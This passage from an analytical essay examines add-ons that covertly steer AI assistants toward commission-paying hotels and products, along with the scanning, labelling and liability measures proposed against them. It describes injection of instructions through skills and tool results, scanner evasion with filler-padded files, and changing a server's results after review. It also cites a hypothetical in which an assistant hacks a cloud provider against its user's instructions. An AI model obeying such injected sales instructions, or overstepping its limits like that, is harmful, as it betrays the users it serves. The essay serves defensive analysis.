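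Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar order of trust but is more explicit about selling. Claude should trust Anthropic, deployers and users, roughly in that order, and should follow a deployer's reasonable instructions even without a stated reason, as an employee would. A deployer may limit Claude to certain tasks or topics but may not turn it against its users. Claude should not manipulate users through false urgency, threats or appeals that exploit their emotions, so a merchant's instruction to invent low stock would break the rules. It should also always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not commands.

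Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that only using the models can show how closely they follow it.

### Where an installed skill falls

Neither order ranks an installed skill's author separately. Under the Spec, an instruction's authority depends on the kind of message that contains it, and for a skill that depends on the framework. If the framework puts the skill's description into a developer message, the description outranks the user. If the model later opens the skill's body with a file-reading tool, the body arrives as a tool result and has no authority of its own. The same author's instructions could therefore outrank the traveller's request if they are in the description and rank below it if they are in the body.

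A skill's body can gain authority by delegation. A framework may instruct the model to follow any skill that fits the task, and the user's decision to install the skill may also count as permission. But an example in the Spec suggests that such permission has limits. A user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should question that step before acting, even though the user told it to follow the page.

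By the same reasoning, the traveller has let the skill help her find a hotel, but hasn't let its author choose one to earn a commission. The hotel case is harder for a model to recognise, because "list partner hotels first" looks like an ordinary instruction about presentation, while turning off a security feature looks suspicious. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

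The October 2025 Spec is clearer about custom GPTs, but its position is worse for users. It names custom GPTs as third-party extensions through which outsiders may act as developers, which would place a maker's instructions above the user's. OpenAI is now directing these makers to plugins. If plugin authors had the same status, the author in case C would outrank the assistant's user.

The 2026 revision covers outside influence more fully. It lists third-party manipulation as one of three main sources of risk and adds guidance on using memories and other context. It also moves a section on side effects from root level to user level, so that users can override it. In the October 2025 version, that section covered spending and instructed the model to consider whether it could trust a tool and whoever was behind it.

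The October 2025 Spec also calls for the model and the user to agree on limits before a long task, including a maximum cost and a list of allowed tools. These limits would help against overspending, but not against a biased choice within the budget. With a limit of 150 euros, the agent could still book either room in Ghent.

### What directories forbid

In late 2025, OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT apps barred apps from serving advertisements or existing mainly to advertise. An app's descriptions, which only the model reads, could not tell the model to prefer that app over others or disparage the alternatives. This would rule out some of the wording that got tools used more often in the experiments on tool descriptions.

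Anthropic's 2025 policy for MCP servers in its directory required a narrow, accurate description of what each tool did and when to use it. It also barred servers from interfering with Claude's use of other servers' tools, and from directing Claude to fetch instructions on how to behave from outside sources.

These rules are clearer about wording than about money. A ban on advertisements may or may not cover an affiliate link on a room that the server would have recommended anyway. The Chrome Web Store's rule for browser extensions is more precise, because it names affiliate links and requires disclosure before installation. The rule against fetching instructions also has a gap. The money-radar skill downloaded a list of products, which its author could have described as data rather than instructions.

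A directory's rules also apply only to the add-ons it lists. Money-radar was on ClawHub, so neither company's rules covered it.

### How ClawHub scans skills

ClawHub strengthened its checks after a wave of malware. In early February 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious, and another company, Koi Security, documented 341 malicious skills. According to Unit 42, ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and another scanner called ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these checks flag as malicious.

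The checks still missed some conventional malware. One skill, omnicogg, had a harmful command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. VirusTotal found nothing wrong, and people could still download the skill in mid-May, two months after the security company JFrog had publicly described it. Two other skills, published on 17 May, included a fake setup step for users to complete, a trick that over 300 earlier malicious skills had used. One received a "Pass" and the other had no verdict.

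A commission scheme is harder to detect because it may contain nothing that a malware scanner would flag. Money-radar included an instruction to always use the links provided. An airline's own booking skill might include the same instruction for a good reason, such as to make sure customers reach the genuine site. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know who earns money from the link and whether the user expects it. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal partnership, it warned that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature.

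On 1 June 2026, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, would help screen skills. The two are working on documentation of what each skill does, and NVIDIA's analysis tool will check every skill. If the documentation states who earns a commission, it could do more than scanning to expose a sales skill. Unit 42's study covered February to May, so it does not show how well the new checks work.

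Unit 42 recommends that organisations verify a skill's publisher, read its files line by line and monitor it for undocumented connections. Monitoring could have exposed money-radar, which contacted an outside site every time an agent used it, but it would not expose a hotel skill whose partner list is written into its file, because that skill needs no suspicious connection.

### A label on every paid item

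Pouryousef and colleagues, who ran the census of advertising on MCP servers, propose a different kind of measure. Servers would attach a standard label to every paid item they return. For the 140-euro room, the label might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the room in Ghent |
|---|---|
| Sponsored | Yes |
| Advertiser | The partner hotel |
| Reason for selection | Has a quiet double room on Friday and pays a commission |
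| Commercial relationship | The server's author earns 12% of the price |
| Link destination | The hotel's own booking page |

The framework would read these fields directly from the tool result and display them next to the room. The traveller would then see the commission even if the model wrote only "I'd take this one". ChatGPT already shows its own ads below the answer, separate from the model's text, according to an audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite.

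The display works best when the agent presents a list of options. If the agent books a room without showing any, the framework would have to add the label to the confirmation. It would also need a way to convey the label by text message or voice. Because the label is part of an MCP result, it would not cover a skill like money-radar that downloads its own list.

The label also depends on the honesty of authors, who have a reason to leave it out. In experiments, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". Suppose an agent picks the partner's room for 90 of every 100 travellers when the room has no label, and for 60 when it has one. At 16.80 euros a booking, the label cuts the author's income from 1,512 euros to 1,008. An author who cares only about money will label the room only if the expected cost of being caught exceeds the 504 euros lost.

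Tool authors already leave out labels that have no downside for them. MCP has an optional marker for tools that only read data, and figures from the census imply that at least 29% of the tools it found did not carry it. Authors would probably use an optional advertising label even less often.

Frameworks and directories could catch some dishonest authors by comparing each item's label with its link. In the census, 41.7% of the ad links contained an affiliate parameter, a visible code that identifies who earns the commission. If a server returns such a link but marks the item as unpaid, software could flag it. A link that goes through the author's own server is weaker evidence of payment, because a site may redirect links just to count clicks. The check would miss a monthly fee that a hotel pays the author, because the fee leaves no trace in the link.

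### Three versions of a hotel add-on

The table shows how these measures apply to three versions of the add-on. One secretly favours partner hotels, one states in its public description that partners pay and come first, and one is neutral when the registry reviews it but favours partners later.

| Measure | Secret preference | Open preference | Preference added after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's order of instructions | Works if the model notices that the text goes beyond the user's request | Unlikely to help, since installing the add-on may count as permission | Same as for a secret preference, because the model reads the new text |
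| A directory's rules | Work only if a reviewer finds the preference | Can exclude the add-on if they ban paid placement | Work only if the directory checks again |
| Malware scanning | Rarely helps | Doesn't help, and isn't meant to | May catch a harmful new file, but not a new ranking |
| Monitoring connections | Helps if the add-on contacts an undocumented site | Doesn't help | Doesn't help if the add-on contacts the same site as before |
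| Advertising label | Helps if a link contradicts it | Tells the user at the moment of choice | Helps if the author updates it, or a link contradicts it |

Some people might accept the open version of such an add-on in exchange for a free service. A ban would take away that option, while a label would leave the choice to users but might not change what they choose.

Changes after review are hardest to control on a live server, because its author can alter the results without submitting anything for review. OpenAI's daily scans can catch a changed tool description, but the author can reorder the hotels a server returns without changing the description.

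None of these measures reliably catches a server that leaves out the 90-euro room. The model receives no suspicious instruction, the scanner finds no harmful code, and the server could return the 140-euro room without a label or affiliate link. A registry could look for such omissions by regularly sending the same hotel request to several servers and comparing the rooms they return. The census showed that automated queries are practical on a large scale. But a server may leave out a room only because it has no data for that hotel, and a dishonest author who recognised the registry's queries could send the registry the full list and everyone else the shorter one.

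## Who should answer for a manipulative add-on

Some manipulative add-ons will get past every rule and scanner, and then someone has to bear the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, found that the platforms that distribute skills rarely offer a clear way to assign responsibility when a third-party skill causes harm.

Who should be held responsible depends partly on what people want responsibility to achieve. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper from a group of lawyers brought together by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It lists accountability, compensation for victims and deterrence as aims, and weighs them against the wish to promote innovation. These aims can point to different parties. For example, an anonymous add-on author abroad may deserve most of the blame but never pay the traveller any compensation.

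### Five grounds for responsibility

People usually blame whoever intended the harm. An AI agent can't answer for its intentions, so a court has to look for a person behind it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case that IMDA discusses, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. Most of the Singapore judges asked what the programmer knew when writing it. A dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake. A skill can provide clearer evidence of intent than a trading program, because a line such as "do not mention the commission" shows what its author wanted.

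**Cheap prevention.** Intent misses people who were merely careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a hotel skill steers 3,000 bookings a year and costs each traveller 50 euros, or 150,000 euros in total. Its author could prevent this by deleting a line. A registry might pay a reviewer 100 euros to find the line, which is a bargain if the registry knows which skill to check. But if only one skill in 5,000 is like this, reviewing them all costs 500,000 euros to prevent a loss of 150,000.

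Most parties know little about a manipulative add-on until someone complains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", where companies can't see beyond the partners they have contracts with. A credible complaint makes review more practical for the registry, which then has to check only one skill. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests judging each party by the information it has about an agent, its ability to alter the agent, and its resources for preventing or repairing harm.

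Courts can sometimes order a company to give up money it made unjustly at someone else's expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists this doctrine, called unjust enrichment, among the legal routes against AI developers. In the Ghent example, the add-on's author would give up 16.80 euros, a third of what the traveller lost. This would deter very little, because most victims never find out. If one steered booking in 50 is discovered, the author still profits unless each discovery costs them more than 840 euros.

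Ability to pay is one ground for holding a party responsible, because only someone with money can compensate the victim. But wealth isn't evidence of wrongdoing, so ability to pay is a better guide to who should compensate the victim first than to who is to blame.

### The case for and against each party

The author bears the most responsibility, having written the instruction when it could easily have been left out, knowing what it earns, and collecting the commission. Some authors may have copied a sales template without thinking about its effects, which weakens the case on intent but not on the other grounds. Authors can be hard to find. Srinivasan (2026), writing about chains of agents built by different companies, points out that even perfect logs can't be used to trace a developer unless a verifiable identity connects each agent to its developer. Commissions offer another way to trace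 an author, since a hotel or an affiliate network has to pay someone. The hotel isn't one of the six parties, but if it knew how its partner won bookings, it shares the author's intent.

In case B, it is fairer for the merchant to compensate the customer and then pursue the skill's author than to leave the customer to pursue the author. The merchant chose the skill, decides how hard it sells and gains from each sale. It can also read the conversations and switch the skill off. A small shop may reply that it can't audit a skill, let alone a live server's results, and that the author's terms of use disclaim all liability. IMDA's group took this concern seriously, warning that companies with more bargaining power can pass risk down the chain until the weakest party holds it. But the weakest party here is the customer, who knows even less than the shop and has no contract with the author.

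Registries and frameworks are the strongest candidates for gatekeepers. Van Loo (2026) describes American laws that already require very large companies, such as Facebook and Citibank, to protect consumers from other businesses. Some evidence suggests that selection helps. *Technical Report* (2026), a security study of skills, found almost no critical problems among the top 100 skills on skills.sh, while its detectors for critical problems flagged up to 10.9% of skills on ClawHub. However, the researchers did not scan the rest of skills.sh, and they looked for security flaws rather than sales pitches.

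The main objection is that strict duties could close open ecosystems. Reviewing each of the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected for 20 minutes would take one person about 19 working years, not counting updates. A volunteer project would have to shut or admit only a few authors, which would benefit the large companies' stores. This is a strong argument against making registries guarantee every skill, but a weak one against lighter duties, such as verifying authors who earn commissions, keeping old versions and acting on complaints. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) goes further and recommends mandatory security reviews that combine software analysis of scripts with checks for overbroad claims in the instructions. Automation reduces the work, but an instruction to list partner hotels first would still be hard to catch automatically.

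Unlike a registry, a framework maker can record what text reached the model and where it came from. But when users run the software themselves, they, not the maker, hold that record.

One argument for holding the model provider responsible is efficiency. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are easier to control once, in the model, than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. One of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested kept payday lenders out of its advice, so training can make a difference. Providers also tend to have the money to pay damages. But a provider can't see every deployment, and a model that rejected every sales instruction would be useless to honest shops.

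Both points are right, but they apply to different behaviour. A model can tell a user about a sponsorship that appears in its context, or avoid pushing expensive loans on someone in distress, without any information about the business. Judging whether favouring certain hotels is legitimate does require that information. Providers can reasonably answer for the first kind of failure, but they have little to answer for when a server hides the cheaper room.

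Users might also be held responsible, since they installed the add-on and could have read it. Some members of IMDA's group worried that shifting all liability away from users would make them careless. The group considered a hypothetical case in which a woman tells her assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive, but while she is asleep it hacks a cloud provider to get the details it needs to book her a class. The group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly.

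By that standard, a traveller who installs a hotel-search skill without opening its files has done nothing wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software companies have sometimes shifted managing risk onto users, which works badly when users don't control the risk. Maier and colleagues consider AI education in schools the most powerful response to sponsored advice, and they also expect comparison services to limit how much extra sponsors charge. Both could reduce future losses without making today's users responsible for them. A user's consent carries more weight if she read a clear notice that partners pay and are listed first.

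### Where legal scholars disagree

Most writers accept that several parties may share responsibility. They disagree about how to divide it and about who loses when nobody can prove what happened.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making each party liable for the layer of the system it controls. A business wouldn't be responsible for layers it can't control just because it is recorded as the AI system's owner. American product liability law favors victims more. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), anyone harmed by a product can bring a claim against any party in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. Dividing liability by layer is fairer among companies, but someone has to establish which layer failed. *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle to do this because agents create long, branching and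 partly hidden chains of cause and effect.

Two proposals are meant to ease the victim's burden without abandoning fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) borrows from American "superfund" rules on cleaning up pollution. Each contributor would be liable for its share of the harm and would have to produce the evidence if it disputed that share. The share would also depend on changes to the system, so a model developer would owe less if someone downstream had removed its safeguards. In a report for Mozilla (2025), the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends shared liability among those at fault, with rules that shift the burden of proof or give access to companies' evidence, and stricter liability in some cases.

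IMDA's group, whose members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, split over strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Supporters said it would spare victims a technical dispute they can't win. Opponents said it would treat careful and careless companies alike and expose both to unlimited claims. The group also discussed having one company compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the others. If the company behind the assistant repays the traveller's 50 euros and recovers it from the add-on's author in four cases out of ten, it loses 30 euros per claim on average, which gives it a good reason to admit only authors it can find.

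There is also disagreement about what counts as a component. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) adapts the rules for companies that supply parts or raw materials. Its factors include each party's expertise, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use, and how much each party contributed to the harm. Srinivasan objects that a car maker chooses its brakes in advance, whereas an agent may choose other agents while it works. Among other solutions, Srinivasan proposes presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. That presumption is easier to justify if the agent found the hotel tool by itself than if the traveller installed it.

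Scholars also differ on how much to borrow from agency law, which governs people who act for others. A principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't control, so Kolt warns that applying the rule naively could reward companies for failing to control their AI. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, similarly fear that the more independence the law ascribes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes giving agents legal entities, called A-corps, through which courts could reach the humans behind them. This would help a stranger harmed by an agent, but it would do less for the traveller, because she is the human behind her own assistant.

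### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. In August 2026, Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argued that the developers of AI assistants are fiduciaries. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers have continuing control over things that matter greatly to users, including their attention, mental health and decisions.
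2. Users can't protect themselves, because they can't inspect how a company trains, monitors or changes its assistant.
3. Users come to rely on the assistant as they share information with it and adapt it to their needs.
4. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, the developer undertakes to do so.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Employers also have power over people who depend on them, but they don't promise to put employees' interests first. A critic could say that a helpful manner isn't a promise either, especially when the terms of service deny it. Lange replies that fiduciary law often recognises an undertaking despite such a denial, and that a general-purpose assistant someone has used for months easily qualifies as having given one.

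A duty of loyalty would let developers make money but not at the user's expense. They would have to eliminate any conflict of interest or, if they couldn't, neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement targets from those who decide how the assistant behaves. If neither worked, they would have to stop the activity. No one would need to prove a loss to establish a breach. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own venture breaks the duty even if the venture succeeds, because the client can't rely on a judgement made under that conflict.

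It is less clear whether this covers conflicts that outsiders introduce. Lange defines loyalty as not putting a user's interests below the developer's own *or a third party's*, and says the duties fall on whoever holds the relevant control. But Lange leaves for later work the question of outsiders capturing the power to revise an assistant, and does not settle how the duties apply to open models that people run themselves. In case C, the developer may have no conflict, because it earns nothing from the hotel.

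Lange's duty of care, which belongs to the same theory, may fit better. It obliges developers to look for patterns of harm that no single user could notice. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers might see that everyone who uses a certain add-on ends up in the same hotel chain. If the company failed to look, it would breach this duty even if it had no stake in the bookings. The drawback, as Lange acknowledges, is that detecting such patterns means watching users more closely.

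The proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues, also from August 2026, covers deployers as well as developers. It would require them to disclose referral fees and affiliate deals, prevent agents under their control from steering users towards commercial partners against the users' interests, and use people's data only for the task unless they agree to more. Some high-stakes actions would need the user's consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues treat agency law only as a model for these duties, so Congress would have to create them, starting with sectors such as health and finance. The law might therefore cover Money-radar's advice on brokerages from the start, and the hotel skill only later.

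Here too, the disclosure rule covers deals made by the agent's developer or deployer, and an add-on's author may be neither. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act also leaves a gap, because it would forbid agents to benefit their provider to the user's detriment, but in case C the benefit goes to someone else. Qiu and Mei suggest a different response to each of three sources of commercial influence: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for a platform that favours its own products, and platform security for outsiders who steer a model without the platform's cooperation. A commission-earning add-on doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because its author is an outsider whom the platform has let in.

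One way to close the gap would be to extend the duty to any add-on author who promises to choose on a user's behalf. An author who advertises "Finds the best hotel for you" makes that promise, but one whose server only returns a price list does not. Companies that supply assistants would keep the duty to monitor.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues for training agents to be loyal to the people they serve, except when that would break the law. An agent trained this way might still treat other people unkindly, though legally, to benefit its user.

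### Separate agents for selling

Tannenbaum, who has a commercial interest in the idea, would leave selling to separate agents. General assistants would compare products for the buyer. Merchants would run their own openly commercial agents, which would have verified facts about the merchants' stock and be able to carry out what they offer.

The proposal treats a sales agent's job as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{qualified progress}] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\text{misrepresented actions}],$$

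subject to minimum standards for how well the product fits and how well the evidence supports the agent's claims, and a ceiling on harm to the consumer. "Qualified progress" means moving a suitable buyer towards a purchase, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for offering something the agent can't do. (The original uses $\lambda$, which has another meaning in the hotel example.) Telling a customer that nothing in the shop meets their needs would count as a correct result.

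Tannenbaum's small experiment shows why the limits matter. A fictional customer worried about outgrowing an office after six months, and the model playing a sales representative recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. A merchant that checked only for sales language would have counted the reply as a success.

Separating buyers' assistants from sellers' assistants is compatible with a duty of loyalty, and may be the simplest way to eliminate the conflict. A personal assistant would serve its user and a shop's assistant would serve the shop, and both would be open about it. That would make case C easier to judge, since a skill that secretly sells does not belong in a buyer's assistant.

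But openness protects people less than the proposal assumes. Investors took a bank chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund even though they knew the bank had an interest. Separation also wouldn't stop a seller's agent from sending misleading text to the buyer's agent, and a strict separation would rule out free assistants that are openly funded by commissions. Tannenbaum leaves the safeguards to merchants and doesn't say who would check them.

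### Applying the grounds to the cases

| Ground | Case A: user writes marketing | Case B: merchant's assistant | Case C: user's own assistant | Case C, altered after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the harm | User, if anyone | Merchant, author or both | Author | Author |
| Could prevent it most cheaply | User, by checking the draft | Merchant, by testing; author, if the merchant can't see the problem | Author | Author, then whoever delivers the update |
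| Knew | User | Author; merchant, if it read the skill or the chats | Author; others after a complaint | Author alone at first |
| Profited | User's business | Merchant, and perhaps the author | Author and partner hotel | Author and partner hotel |
| Can pay | User's business | Usually the merchant | Hotel or assistant's supplier, if not the author | Hotel or assistant's supplier, if not the author |

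In case A, all five grounds point to the user, who decides what to send. The people who receive a misleading email didn't choose to rely on an agent, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats liability to such outsiders separately from liability for relying on an agent by choice. The skill's author shares responsibility with the user only if the false claims come from the skill itself, or if the author knows that a customer is using the skill to deceive.

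In case B, too, all the grounds support making the merchant answer to the customer. How much the merchant can recover from the author depends on what each knew. If the skill's instructions openly included "create urgency" and the merchant installed it for that reason, the two share the blame. If the server behind the skill reported false stock levels that the merchant had no reason to doubt, the author should bear most of the final cost.

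Case C produces agreement about blame and disagreement about payment. Intent, knowledge, profit and cheap prevention all point to the author. If the author has vanished, compensation requires choosing among parties that did much less wrong, and three disputed facts matter most:

- **What the hotel knew.** A hotel that approved hidden promotion is the natural one to pay, since it profited and is easy to find.
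- **What the supplier of the assistant knew, or could have found out cheaply.** The case against it is strong if it ignored a complaint, and weak if the preference had left no trace.
- **What reached the model.** If the commission was in the context and the model left it out, the provider contributed to the harm. If the server hid the cheaper room, the provider didn't.

If none of these facts shows who is responsible, either the traveller bears the loss or the companies that benefit from add-ons share it. Choosing between them is a policy question that more evidence about the booking wouldn't settle.

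If an author changes an add-on after the user installs it, little argument remains for blaming the user, because she agreed to a different version. The companies' responsibility depends on how the change was delivered. If it came in a new skill file, the registry that distributed the file could have compared it with the old one, and a framework that installed it automatically left the user no chance to refuse. If the author changed only the results from a live server, neither company received a file to check, and the author may be the only party who knew.

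Someone also has to prove when the change happened. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer. If frameworks kept similar records for add-ons, an investigator could compare the hotels a server returned in March with those it returned in June. Without them, the add-on's author could claim that the preference had always been there and that the traveller had accepted it.
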